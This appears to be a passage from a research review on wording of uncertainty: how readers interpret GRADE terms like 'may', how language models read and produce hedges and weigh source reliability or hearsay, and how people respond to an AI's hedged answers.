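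These null results deserve some weight because the researchers had specified the comparisons in advance in a protocol, *Communicating Uncertainty From Limitations in Quality of Evidence to the Public* (2019), and expected the wording to matter. But with about 200 people per summary, the trial could easily have missed small effects. The share who considered the benefit proven was 4 percentage points lower with "may" than with "can", and the true difference could plausibly be as large as 10 points. The trial does rule out that changing "show" to "indicate" transforms how most readers see a drug.

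Presentation may explain why a label worked in America when these sentences barely worked in Germany. The American graphic contrasted the two ends of the scale in a short, separate line. The German summaries were neutral in tone and put the reasons for doubt after the claim that the drug works. Büchter and colleagues suggest that a warning placed first might have a larger effect. The two effects may also differ less than they appear to, since the effect of Schneider's label on perceived effectiveness was close to the smallest that the German trial could reliably detect.

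### Plain language against GRADE language

*Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding* (Holst, Woloshin and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct comparison of official and everyday wording, from two trials in the United States and Norway. Participants read about a real study of whether wearing glasses protects against COVID-19. The summary described the uncertainty in GRADE's terms, in plainer language, or not at all. Half of the versions also gave a margin of error. The right answer to "How sure are you about the effect?" was "mixed but more unsure than sure". The table covers the versions without a margin of error.

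| | No wording about certainty | GRADE language | Plain language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right about how sure to be, US | 21% | 33% | 37% |
| Right about how sure to be, Norway | 43% | 42% | 53% |
| Agreed that not enough is known, US | 67% | 80% | 89% |
| Agreed that not enough is known, Norway | 81% | 79% | 82% |

Across both countries, plain language significantly improved the answers to both questions, but the improvement was modest. At best, about half of the people who read plain language chose the right level of certainty. The results for GRADE language were inconclusive. Neither wording helped people understand how uncertain the evidence on *harms* was.

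The margin of error helped people see that the glasses might reduce the risk a little but might also increase it, although 73% of those who saw it still didn't choose that answer. It also undid much of the benefit of plain language. In Norway, adding a margin of error to the plain wording reduced the share of people who were right about how sure to be from 53% to 37%, because more people said they were "very unsure". Two statements of uncertainty can therefore create more doubt than the writer intended, much as readers can count an assistant's doubt about a memo twice.

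These figures call for some caution because Holst and colleagues dropped 26% of the Americans after randomisation, compared with 9% of the Norwegians, for reasons such as failing attention checks or finishing too fast. If one wording bored or confused people more than another, dropping those who failed the checks could make the groups less comparable.

In an earlier trial, a redesigned Cochrane summary also seemed to improve understanding of the quality of evidence. But Büchter and colleagues point out that it contained catchphrases that matched the correct answers, so people may have recognized the words without understanding them. Another trial they describe may be a better model. Researchers told people that the evidence for a new drug had weaknesses and explained what those weaknesses meant for them. This changed the share who intended to take the drug by 12 percentage points in one case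 and 19 in the other.

### What "may reduce" can mean

A patient with tinnitus who reads "This drug may reduce tinnitus" could take it to mean that the drug helps some people and not others, or that nobody knows whether it helps anyone. GRADE intends something like the second meaning. The first is at least as natural in everyday speech, and it would be true of most drugs that work.

In a hypothetical example, excellent trials show that drug A relieves tinnitus in 12 of every 100 people who take it. Drug B relieved it in 40 of every 100 people in one small, badly run trial. A sceptical doctor thinks there is a 30% chance that drug B works as well as that trial suggested, and a 70% chance that it does nothing. A patient's chance of relief from drug B is therefore 0.3 × 40%, or 12%, the same as from drug A.

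If the patient has to choose today, and the drugs have the same cost and side effects, the two are equally good choices, so someone who hears "may" as "a small chance that it will help me" is not making a mistake. The difference between the drugs matters in other decisions. A better trial of drug B would raise the patient's chance to about 40% or cut it to zero, so it may be worth waiting for, while another trial of drug A would change very little. A health service that treats 10,000 people will help about 1,200 with drug A, but either 4,000 or none with drug B.

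A patient needs both numbers to do this calculation, and "may" gives neither. It indicates that the certainty of the evidence is low, whatever the size of the effect. Santesso and colleagues give the example of waiving the fees for cataract surgery, which nearly doubled the number of people who had the operation. The certainty was low, so the right sentence is still that waiving fees "may" increase the number. It is easy to misread "may" as a statement about size, and the results of real reviews will sometimes seem to confirm that reading. In an example from Schünemann and colleagues, probiotics "probably" prevent diarrhoea in children under five who are taking antibiotics, and "may" prevent it in older children. The effect was also smaller in the older group, where probiotics prevented about 2 cases per 100 children, compared with 13 in the younger group.

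"May not" is more ambiguous than "may". In the GRADE table, "X may reduce the symptom" and "X may not reduce the symptom" stand for opposite findings, the first a worthwhile effect and the second little or no effect. In ordinary English, both sentences can be true of the same drug, and some people would say they mean the same thing. "This memo may not be reliable" is ambiguous in the same way.

Changing the key word does not help much. *Nutrimedia*, a Spanish website that checks claims about food, uses GRADE to give each claim a verdict. It calls claims with moderate certainty "probably true" and those with low certainty "possibly true". This makes a rating of the studies look like the probability that a claim is true. The site also treats "possibly true" and "possibly false" as separate verdicts, although a reader could reasonably apply both to any unsettled claim.

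None of the trials shows directly how many people take "may" in each way. Büchter and colleagues think that the public generally doesn't distinguish the quality of evidence from the size of an effect, and cite interviews in which users of Cochrane summaries ignored or merged the four levels, whatever words the summaries used. Their own trial can't confirm this, because one of its possible answers was that Oroxil "may possibly help". People could choose that answer if they believed that the drug certainly works for a fifth of patients, or if they believed that the studies were poor. A better test would ask separately how many people in 100 the drug helps and how likely a large new study is to change that figure.

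Until somebody runs that test, the obvious remedy is to use two sentences: "In the studies, this drug helped 40 people in 100. The studies were small and badly run, so the true number could be much lower, or even zero." The first gives the size of the effect and the second gives the reason for doubt. No trial has shown that people understand this version better, but it depends much less on how they interpret "may".

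### Intentions and actions

Because these trials were randomised, they can show that a wording caused people to answer differently, but not whether those answers matter in practice. In nine of the ten trials in the 2014 meta-analysis, participants were imagining a prescription. The statin patients were judging a medicine they took, but nobody checked whether they kept taking it. None of the ten trials had any follow-up, so they can't show whether the effect of a word lasts.

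People's stated intentions are also less predictable than their interpretations of a word. Schneider's "low" label reduced intentions in one experiment but not the other. In the trials by Holst and colleagues, plain language on its own made Norwegians 14 to 19 percentage points less likely to say they would wear glasses during a COVID-19 surge, depending on whether the summary also gave a margin of error. In the United States, only the versions that combined wording about certainty with a margin of error had a clear effect, of about 21 points.

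People act on warnings about medicines. In 1995, letters to British doctors and news reports warned that newer contraceptive pills raised the risk of blood clots by 100%. Many women stopped taking the pill, and many unwanted pregnancies followed, although the risk of clots had risen by as little as 0.014 percentage points. This was not an experiment, and the misleading part was a number given without a baseline. But it suggests that what patients do would be a better outcome measure than a six-point scale. Researchers could give patients starting a medicine one of two leaflets and count how many in each group collect a second packet.

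## How language models use hedges and respond to doubtful documents

When a user pastes a document into an AI assistant, the language model behind the assistant has to interpret any hedges in the document and choose its own for the reply. Researchers have tested both, mostly by asking models for numbers. On average, models read common probability words much as people do. Their own hedges are a less reliable guide to whether their answers are right. Many models also give an unreliable website almost as much weight as a reliable one.

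### The numbers models give for words

Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched the numbers people give for some English probability words but not others. Petridis and colleagues tested a larger and newer group of 19 models, from small open ones such as Mistral-7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model gave a number from 0 to 100 for each of 11 expressions, shown without a surrounding sentence, and repeated this ten times. The researchers compared the results with the human averages that Mosteller and Youtz had collected.

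The models ranked the words in the same order as people, and they nearly always gave "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" the obvious values. The biggest difference was for "possible", which the models put at about 51 and people at about 37. The models also rated most of the other words a little higher than people did. They put "likely" and "unlikely" about 5 points higher on average, but "very likely" and "very unlikely" differed by only 1 or 2 points.

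Petridis and colleagues warn that a patient who reads that side effects are "unlikely" may therefore feel safer than the model's own number warrants. That is true on average, but a difference of 5 points matters little when two readers picked at random can easily differ by 17. The researchers also found evidence that the models' numbers are further from people's for negative words such as "unlikely" than for positive ones such as "likely". The extra difference averaged 2.1 points. They call this evidence suggestive, which seems right, because the difference was barely significant on one test, not quite significant on another, and not significant at all when the models had to explain their answers.

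Asking for an explanation usually made a model's answers more consistent. But several leading models, which had given nearly the same number for "possible" every time, varied much more when they had to explain it. They may have been switching between the two meanings that divide human readers. Explanations also caused some strange mistakes. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, sometimes reversed the scale and gave "impossible" a high number. Another small model once put "almost certain" at 1% because it had estimated how likely anybody was to type the researchers' question.

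### From number to word and back

A model could read words as people do and still use them differently when it writes. Petridis and colleagues checked for this with a round trip. They gave a model a number, such as 30, and asked for a word or short phrase to describe that probability. In a separate query, they asked the model what number that word or phrase stands for. If the model described 30 as "unlikely" and then said "unlikely" stands for 20, the error was 10 points. Each model's score was its average error over 150 round trips.

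| Model | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 9.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.0 |
| Llama3-8B | 27.7 |

The last three models did worse than a model that always returned 50, which would have an average error of 25. Some error is unavoidable because models use only a limited set of words. GPT-5.5 returned 15 different numbers, and even a perfectly consistent model with 15 evenly spaced numbers would be off by about 1.7 points on average.

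A low error means that a model interprets hedges the same way it uses them. A model that called 30% "likely" and also read "likely" as 30% would have a perfect score but mislead nearly everybody. The large models are consistent and also read the words roughly as people do, so their "unlikely" probably means about what an average reader would expect. The smallest models may not recover the number behind even their own hedges.

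The test also skips the hardest part of an assistant's job, because the researchers supplied the number. An assistant asked about a plant closure has to work out the number before it can choose a word. OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models than those in this study, and they may do better on the round trip.

### Somebody else's hedge

Supplied evidence often contains its own hedges. If a union newsletter's writer calls it "probable" that the plant will close, an assistant summarizing the newsletter should report how sure the writer was, even if its own estimate differs.

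Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, tested whether models interpret hedges as people do. They showed 94 people and 10 models sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and asked what probability Maria had in mind. Respondents knew nothing about the boss's pets, so their answers should depend only on the hedge. Seven of the ten models matched the typical human answers better than an individual person did on average, partly because the models' answers varied less than people's.

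The researchers then used statements that are plainly true or false, such as one about the capital of Peru. Whether the statement is true should not affect the answer, because the question is still what the speaker thinks. People's answers hardly changed, but the six best models gave numbers that were 7 points lower, on average, when the statement was false, because the numbers partly reflected the models' own opinion instead of the speaker's.

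The gap depended heavily on the word. It was 49.5 points for "possible" but about 6 for "uncertain". The study used 14 expressions, so if these figures cover the same six models, "possible" accounts for about half of the 7-point average. When the researchers repeated the test with 400 statements from school science questions, nine of the ten models again gave lower numbers for false statements, by 6 to 17 points.

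ChatGPT also expressed different levels of certainty when it wrote headlines for two similar passages in June 2024. Belem and colleagues gave it the passages, each reporting that scientists thought something "probable". For the passage on human activity as the main driver of climate change, ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" it. For the passage on early vaccination and autism, it wrote that a study "suggests possible link". Vaccines do not cause autism, but somebody who reads only the second headline would think that the scientists in the passage were less sure than they were, and would not know that ChatGPT had added doubt.

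This can mislead the job-seeker, who initially puts the chance of closure at 20% and will refuse the job if that chance rises above 30%. Suppose the newsletter has used "probable" for 60% of the plants that went on to close and 15% of those that did not, and "possible" for 30% and 20% respectively. "Probable" then has a likelihood ratio of 4 and should raise the chance to 50%, while "possible" has a ratio of 1.5 and should raise it to 27%. If the assistant thinks closure improbable and changes the newsletter's "probable" to "possible", the job-seeker will take the job. Their initial 20% already allowed for closures being uncommon, so the change of wording leads them to count that twice.

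An assistant can avoid this problem by quoting the newsletter's hedge and giving its own opinion in a separate sentence. The problem may matter less with current models, since the ten models in this study date from 2024 or earlier. Petridis and colleagues used newer models but tested words without a speaker, so their results don't show whether the problem remains.

### Whether a model's own hedges mean anything

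In March 2025, the Columbia Journalism Review gave chatbots extracts from news articles and asked them to identify details such as the headline, date and publisher. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged only 7.5% of its responses, and never declined to answer. Even if all of those hedges were on wrong answers, about eight in nine wrong answers would have had no hedge.

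When models are told to hedge, their hedges give some indication of whether their answers are right. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* describes a test in which GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 answered questions in several subjects, using hedges from a list. The researchers replaced each hedge with the average number that people give it, then checked whether right answers tended to have higher numbers than wrong ones. Right answers did tend to have higher numbers in seven of the eight combinations of model and question set. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics, where the hedges did worse than chance.

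The same researchers then used an algorithm to give each hedge the number that best predicts whether the answer is right. For GPT-4o on science questions, "very likely" got 0.36, far below the human average of 0.85. This does not show that GPT-4o is right only 36% of the time when it says "very likely". The algorithm learned from just 300 questions per subject, so many hedges must have been rare. It gave the same number to "can", "reasonable to assume" and "very likely", and it gave "likely" a zero. The method would be better used on a few common hedges, with many more answers collected for each.

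Researchers can also judge a model's hedges by comparing them with its internal confidence, which they can estimate separately from what the model writes. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) found that models struggle to use different hedges for different levels of confidence. The confidence behind a hedge also shifted with the kind of question and its difficulty, though the ranking of hedges by confidence was somewhat more stable. A reader who has learned how much confidence a model's "probably" expresses on history questions therefore can't assume it expresses the same amount on medical ones, but "probably" may still express more confidence than "possibly". In larger models, the meaning of each hedge was more stable, but the hedges were no better at separating high confidence from low.

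### Training for faithful wording

Faithful wording is hedging that matches the confidence a model has by some independent measure. A common measure is whether the model gives the same answer when somebody asks the same question many times. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, used it to train three fairly small open models:

1. Ask the model a question ten times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ.
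2. For each answer, find the share of the other nine that do not contradict it.
3. Look up the hedge for that share in a table, which the researchers based on Vogel and colleagues' survey data.
4. Rewrite the answer to include the hedge.
5. Train the model on thousands of these rewritten answers, so that it learns to choose the hedge without answering ten times.

For example, suppose eight of ten answers to a question about a film's director name Woody Allen and the other two name other people. Each of the eight agrees with seven of the other nine answers, or 78%. In the table, "quite likely" covers 70% to 80%, so the model learns to say that the director was quite likely Woody Allen.

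The researchers compared how sure each answer sounded with how consistent the model's answers were. A score of 1 means a perfect match. A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5, because the score gives equal weight to every level of consistency.

| | Score for faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.52–0.53 |
| Before training, with a request to express uncertainty | 0.55–0.59 |
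| After training, with the hedge worked into the sentence | 0.71–0.79 |

The ranges cover the three models. Asking for hedges helped very little, while training helped a lot. The largest model improved about as much on two sets of questions it had not trained on, and training lowered its accuracy by at most 3.6 percentage points.

The table's two lowest hedges could mislead readers badly. An answer gets "impossible" if no more than 10% of the other answers agree with it, and "almost impossible" if more than 10% but no more than 20% do. After training, the largest model used one of these two hedges in more than half of its test answers. One of its answers was "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us." Michell was only a guess, but readers will think the sentence means that he almost certainly didn't direct the film. "I don't know, but my best guess is Roger Michell" would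 be much clearer.

The score can't reveal this problem, because the scoring used the same table of hedges as the training. When Eikema and colleagues trained the model with different hedges and adjusted the scoring to match, the score was just as high (0.80). Models can evidently learn to follow a table, but the researchers did not test whether readers understand the words in it.

Faithful answers can also be wrong. On the main set of test questions, the largest model was right only 22% of the time after training. The researchers acknowledge that a model giving the same wrong answer ten times out of ten will learn to call it "certain".

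### Why agreement does not measure a document

Faithful wording would not help the job-seeker much. Suppose somebody gives an assistant the memo and asks ten times when the plant will close. The memo gives June as the date, so the assistant will probably answer "June" every time. By the measure used in training, the assistant should then say that the plant is *certain* to close in June.

Agreement among the answers measures how clearly the memo answers the question, and has little to do with whether readers should believe it. A forged memo would produce as much agreement as an equally clear genuine one, and even a genuine memo might produce much less if the scan was blurred and the month could be June or July.

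Comparing the assistant's estimates of the chance of closure with and without the memo would be a little better, but it would show only how much the memo changed the estimate. The job-seeker wants to know how much the memo should have changed it, and that requires some outside fact about the source, such as how often it has been right.

### Reliable and unreliable websites

*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of whether models take sources into account. The researchers asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans viewed God as a judge in 1973. They then told the model that a named news website had given a certain answer, and asked it to answer again. The website's answer was either correct or wrong by a factor of two or three. The 132 websites varied in popularity and in reliability,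 which the researchers measured by combining existing ratings. They ran nearly 670,000 trials.

A sensible reader would change their answer more for a reliable website than for an unreliable one, but the models barely did. When the researchers compared trials with the same question and the same error, the models changed their answers more for the more reliable website only 51% or 52% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Popularity had about twice as much influence as reliability, but that was still tiny.

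| What happened after the model heard the website's answer | Share of trials |
|---|---|
| The model was right and kept its answer | 28% |
| The model was right and changed its answer | 8% |
| The model was wrong and moved closer to the truth | 21% |
| The model was wrong and moved further from the truth | 22% |
| The model was wrong and kept its answer | 20% |

Four in five of the websites' answers in the experiment were false, which penalized models that trusted them. Real websites are presumably right more often, so trusting them would do less damage. Even so, a model should be able to keep an answer that is already right. When the website was wrong, the models gave up a correct answer 29% of the time on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 47% of such cases and GPT-5, the best model on this measure, in 8%.

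Newer and larger models were generally better at rejecting false answers, but no better at telling good websites from bad ones. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that a model can reject an implausible number by reasoning about it, but needs specific knowledge to judge a website. This explanation fits the results, and it suggests that an assistant will be least able to protect users when a document's claims are plausible and only its source is suspect, as with the memo about the plant.

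Lack of knowledge is only part of the problem. In another version of the test, the models had to rate the website's reliability before giving their new answer. Their ratings agreed moderately well with the existing ones (a correlation of 0.41), so they had some information about the sources. They also changed their answers more for websites that they had rated highly. A website's real reliability still had a small overall effect, but a larger one than before. This step takes almost no extra effort, so it seems worth asking an assistant to state what information it has about a document's source before it uses the document.

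Telling the models to weigh new evidence in proportion to its reliability worked less well. They took more account of the source, but they also changed their answers too much and gave up correct answers more often.

A weakness of the basic test is that the model had only the user's word that the website had given the answer, so it might reasonably have ignored the website's reputation. The researchers therefore told two of the models either that a web search had confirmed the website's answer or that the answer came from a retrieved extract, and the results were similar.

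### Two documents that disagree

More encouragingly, *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that models clearly favoured more credible sources, for example institutions over individuals and social media. The researchers gave them conflicting information about invented facts, so that the models could not rely on what they already knew.

Two differences between the experiments help reconcile these results. With the invented facts, the models had only the source to go on, whereas in the website experiment they already had an answer of their own. The difference between an institution and a stranger on social media is also more obvious than the difference between two news websites. An assistant may therefore do fairly well if a user pastes an unsigned memo alongside the company's official denial, but badly if the user pastes only the memo.

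But when the same claim from a less credible source appeared several times, models came to prefer it to the claim from the more credible source. Instructions in the prompt did not solve the problem, but a special form of training combined with a prompt about credibility did. If the job-seeker pastes three forum posts that all copy the memo, the assistant may treat them as three separate pieces of evidence. Telling the assistant that the posts have a common origin would help, but these results suggest that it may not be enough.

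### "Someone said"

A document's reliability can also depend on whether its author knows something or is only repeating it. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, tested whether models make this distinction, using models that ranged from small open ones to recent commercial ones such as gpt-6.1-sol. Each item described a scene and asked how likely a statement about it was. The model then got one more detail that made the statement more or less likely. For example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest that it has rained, but a water-splashing festival nearby would be another explanation. The detail followed "Here is something else you learned" in half of the cases and "Someone said that" in the other half.

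Jhang ran the test on 15 combinations of model and settings. In 13 of them, a detail that "someone said" had significantly less effect than one the model had "learned". For four of the models, the table shows the average effect of a "learned" detail and how much smaller the effect was when "someone said" it.

| Model | Average effect of a "learned" detail | Reduction with "someone said", supporting details | Reduction with "someone said", opposing details |
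|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6.1-sol | 25 points | 10% | 33% |
| claude-sonnet-5.5 | 22 points | 6% | 25% |
| gemini-3.8-flash (high effort) | 28 points | 11% | 18% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 18 points | 10% | 1% |

Averaged over both kinds of detail, gpt-6.1-sol discounted hearsay by about a fifth. Jhang makes no claim about whether that is the right amount, because nobody had worked out how much each detail should count. But suppose that a detail, if certainly true, would raise the chance of a statement from 50% to 75%, and its opposite would lower it to 25%. If the detail comes from somebody who is right nine times in ten, it should raise the chance to 70%, a rise of 20 points instead of 25, which is a fifth less. So gpt-6.1-sol treated an anonymous "someone" roughly like a person who is right 90% of the time. That may be reasonable for a casual remark about the weather, but it would be far too generous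 for an unsigned memo about a plant closure.

The commercial models also seem to have discounted hearsay more when it opposed the statement than when it supported it. For gpt-6.1-sol, adding "someone said" reduced the effect of supporting details by about a tenth and that of opposing details by about a third. Jhang noticed this afterwards and did not test it statistically, so it may not hold up. If it does, the wording of a question could matter a good deal. A rumour of closure supports the statement "the plant will close" but opposes "the plant will stay open", so a job-seeker who asked whether the plant will stay open might get a reply that gives the rumour less weight than if they had asked whether it will close.

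Hearsay occasionally moved a model in the wrong direction. This happened to gpt-6.1-sol in 12% of cases with "someone said" and 9% of cases without it. A few of these cases may resemble the weak evidence effect in people, but others are probably noise.

### How the user words the claim

Users often indicate how much an assistant should trust the evidence they supply, for example by writing "I've heard that the plant is closing" or "Remember that the plant is closing". In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) tested whether such differences in wording matter. They took 3,462 facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and phrased a false version of each in 19 ways. They checked whether a model that had known the fact would go along with the false version. The analysis covered 16 open models of small or medium size.

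Across the models, some wordings were consistently more persuasive than others:

- **More persuasive:** orders ("Remember that London is the capital of France"), appeals to an authority, formal language, emotional appeals, and language suitable for a small child.
- **Less persuasive:** "might be", reports of what somebody else believes ("My brother believes…"), questions, and statements about what would be true if the facts were different.

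"Suppose that London is the capital of France" was also among the more persuasive wordings, but a model that goes along with it is only doing what the user asked. The other results are more worrying, because an order to remember something is no evidence that it is true, and formal language is easy to fake. An appeal to a real authority should count for something, but the model couldn't check whether the authority had made the claim. The plant memo's heading, "internal memo", might make it more persuasive for the same reason.

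The models did respond sensibly to some signs of doubt, since "might be" and "My brother believes" made them less likely to accept a false claim. But "I've heard that" had no consistent effect compared with the other wordings. This differs from Jhang's result for "Someone said that", perhaps because the models only had to answer yes or no, which would hide a small loss of confidence.

In two of the three model families, larger models were less likely to accept false claims. Models given the extra training that turns them into assistants were also usually less likely to accept them. The models that most people use are larger still, so they may well reject the claim that London is the capital of France, even when told to remember it. They may be more likely to accept a false claim when they have no knowledge that contradicts it, such as a wrong closing date for a particular factory.

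The experiment nearly tests whether an assistant's doubt fades when the user vouches for a document, but each claim appeared only once, and the models had no chance to object. It also doesn't show what words an assistant would use to express its doubt. Until somebody tests that directly, the job-seeker would do better to introduce the memo with "Somebody sent me this, and I don't know who wrote it" than with "Remember that the plant is closing in June". The first version is also more useful because it includes what the job-seeker knows about the source.

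## Experiments with people who read an AI's hedges

A hedge that matches a model's confidence is useful only if readers respond to it. Researchers have tested whether they do by showing people an AI's answers with and without hedges. Their experiments measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse. Trust is an attitude, such as wanting to use the system again. Agreement is how often readers give the same answer as the AI. Correct reliance means accepting the AI's answer when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

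A hedge can make readers trust an AI less and agree with it less often without helping them tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose half of an AI's yes-or-no answers are right, and readers accept 80% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones. If hedges cut both figures to 60%, readers will agree with the AI less often but still be right half the time.

In nearly all of these experiments, the AI doubts its own answer, not something the reader has supplied.

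### Judging whether an answer is right

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well readers can tell whether a model's answer is correct. In the first experiment, 122 Americans each read a model's answers and explanations for 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Participants did not see the model's internal confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities the model gave to possible answers.

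The researchers scored the readers and the models in two ways. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. If readers give each answer in a group a 90% chance of being right and only 60% are right, the error for that group is 30 points. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%.

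| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error: model's own confidence | 10.4 | 15.4 | 14.1 |
| Calibration error: readers of ordinary explanations | 26.4 | 29.1 | 16.5 |
| Calibration error: readers of matched hedges | 15.0 | 22.5 | 11.1 |
| Discrimination: model's own confidence | 75% | 75% | 78% |
| Discrimination: readers of ordinary explanations | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| Discrimination: readers of matched hedges | 69% | 65% | 69% |

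Readers of the ordinary explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the multiple-choice questions, they also generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

The figures for matched hedges come from a second experiment, in which 179 people read explanations that began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Each step down in certainty clearly lowered readers' estimates, whichever model wrote the explanation. The researchers also varied the length. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. A third version gave only the hedge and the answer, in about 9 words. Readers were more confident in longer explanations, but the extra words did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. So an assistant that gives a job-seeker a long list of reasons to doubt a memo may make its doubt more convincing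 than the reasons justify.

Each answer in this experiment appeared with all three hedges, so the hedges were unrelated to the model's confidence. To simulate hedges that matched confidence, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings for which the two agreed. For GPT-3.5, that meant "not sure" when the model's confidence was 65% or less, "sure" when it was above 75%, and "somewhat sure" in between. Matching closed between 35% and 65% of the gap in discrimination between readers and models. It closed 71% of the gap in calibration for GPT-3.5 and 48% for PaLM 2. For GPT-4o, readers' estimates became better calibrated than the model's confidence.

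These gains are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the cutoffs that worked best on the same ratings. When they averaged over all the cutoffs they had tried for GPT-3.5, matching closed only about 37% of the gap in discrimination, instead of 65%. The explanations also differed in more than their hedges. In one "not sure" explanation, GPT-3.5 ended by calling a different option correct.

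Matched hedges improved participants' judgment but not the accuracy of their own answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Somebody who learns that an answer is unreliable still needs a better source, and these participants had only their own knowledge.

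### Answers without a hedge

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) measured what people do when an AI's answer has no hedge. They showed 25 Americans questions about obscure capital cities and the opening words of a reply from an AI called Marvin, such as "I'm certain it's" or "Perhaps it's". Participants never saw the city Marvin named. They chose whether to rely on Marvin or look up the capital later.

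Participants relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time when the opening expressed certainty or was plain, such as "The answer is", and only about 10% of the time when it expressed doubt. The result for plain openings supports van Elswyk's argument that a plain statement signals knowledge. A hedge would probably reduce reliance far less in ordinary use, since these participants had only the opening to judge by and could look up the capital with no effort.

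The result for plain answers matters because models often leave their mistakes unhedged. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones. A hedge therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 2.2 in favour of the answer being wrong, which makes it weak evidence, much like the plant memo. A reader who checked only the hedged answers would miss three-quarters of the errors.

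Zhou and colleagues then had three more groups of 25 people play 50 rounds with Marvin and learn after each one whether they had chosen well. In one group, Marvin hedged only wrong answers, and players soon used the hedges almost perfectly. In another, Marvin gave five wrong answers with great confidence during the first 20 rounds. Its wording was accurate in the last 30, but these players chose correctly in only 86% of them. In the third group, Marvin hedged five right answers during the first 20 rounds, and players chose correctly in 98% of the last 30.

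If this carries over to documents, wrongly vouching for a few will do more lasting damage to an assistant's credibility than wrongly doubting a few. However, the groups were small, and the researchers had removed the lowest-scoring fifth of the players.

### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

Hedges had a much smaller effect when people could read whole answers. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions. Three of the four groups saw answers, with links, that the researchers had adapted from Microsoft's Copilot and attributed to a fictional search engine. Four of the eight answers were wrong. One of these groups saw no hedges. For the other two, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). The fourth group had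 no AI, and everybody could search the internet.

| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 81% | 75% | 78% | 58% |
| Gave the right answer | 64% | 73% | 68% | 74% |
| Willingness to use the AI (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | not asked |

People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI less, gave more right answers and were less willing to use the system than people who saw no hedges. All three differences were statistically significant, while impersonal hedges had no significant effect on any of the three measures. Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges have stronger effects. But when they compared the two kinds of hedge directly, only willingness to use the AI differed significantly, so the experiment doesn't establish that "I'm not sure" improves accuracy more than "It's not clear".

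An exploratory analysis comes closer to measuring correct reliance. It separates the questions that the AI got right from those it got wrong.

| | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group with no hedges | 89% | 67% | 22 |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92% | 56% | 36 |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89% | 48% | 41 |
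| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 95% | 67% | 28 |
| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 83% | 52% | 31 |
| Group with no AI (gave the same answer by chance or research) | 78% | 35% | 43 |

The hedges appeared at random on right and wrong answers, so they didn't indicate which answers were wrong, and any improvement had to come from readers being more careful. After an answer with a first-person hedge, 34% of people reported doing their own internet search, compared with 23% after an answer without one. The first-person group also seems to have been more careful with answers that had no hedge, perhaps because seeing "I'm not sure" so often made them wary of the whole system. Even so, they accepted about half of the wrong answers that had a hedge.

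Each hedge replaced the "Yes" or "No" that opened the original answer. Some of the effect may therefore come from losing a clear verdict rather than from the hedge.

Readers also explained the doubt differently depending on the wording. When the researchers asked why the AI had expressed uncertainty, 21% of the first-person group blamed the AI's limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group was somewhat more likely to mention unreliable or conflicting information, or a hard question (52% against 41%). If an assistant doubts a memo, "It's not clear who wrote this" might therefore direct readers' attention to the memo better than "I'm not sure about this", though nobody has tested that.

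### Languages, levels and labels

The same hedge may not work equally well in every language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, used a task like the one with Marvin. For each of French, German and Japanese, 45 bilingual people saw 30 openings in that language and 30 in English. People relied on confident openings 79% of the time in Japanese, 66% in English, 62% in German and 55% in French.

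When the researchers told GPT-4o to express its certainty, most of the expressions it used in Japanese were hedges. People were also more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English, so the hedges may give Japanese readers less protection. Rathi and colleagues suggest that readers discount hedges in a language where hedging is normal. This is plausible, but the same people also relied more on *confident* openings in Japanese, so they may have been more willing to rely on the AI in Japanese whether or not it hedged.

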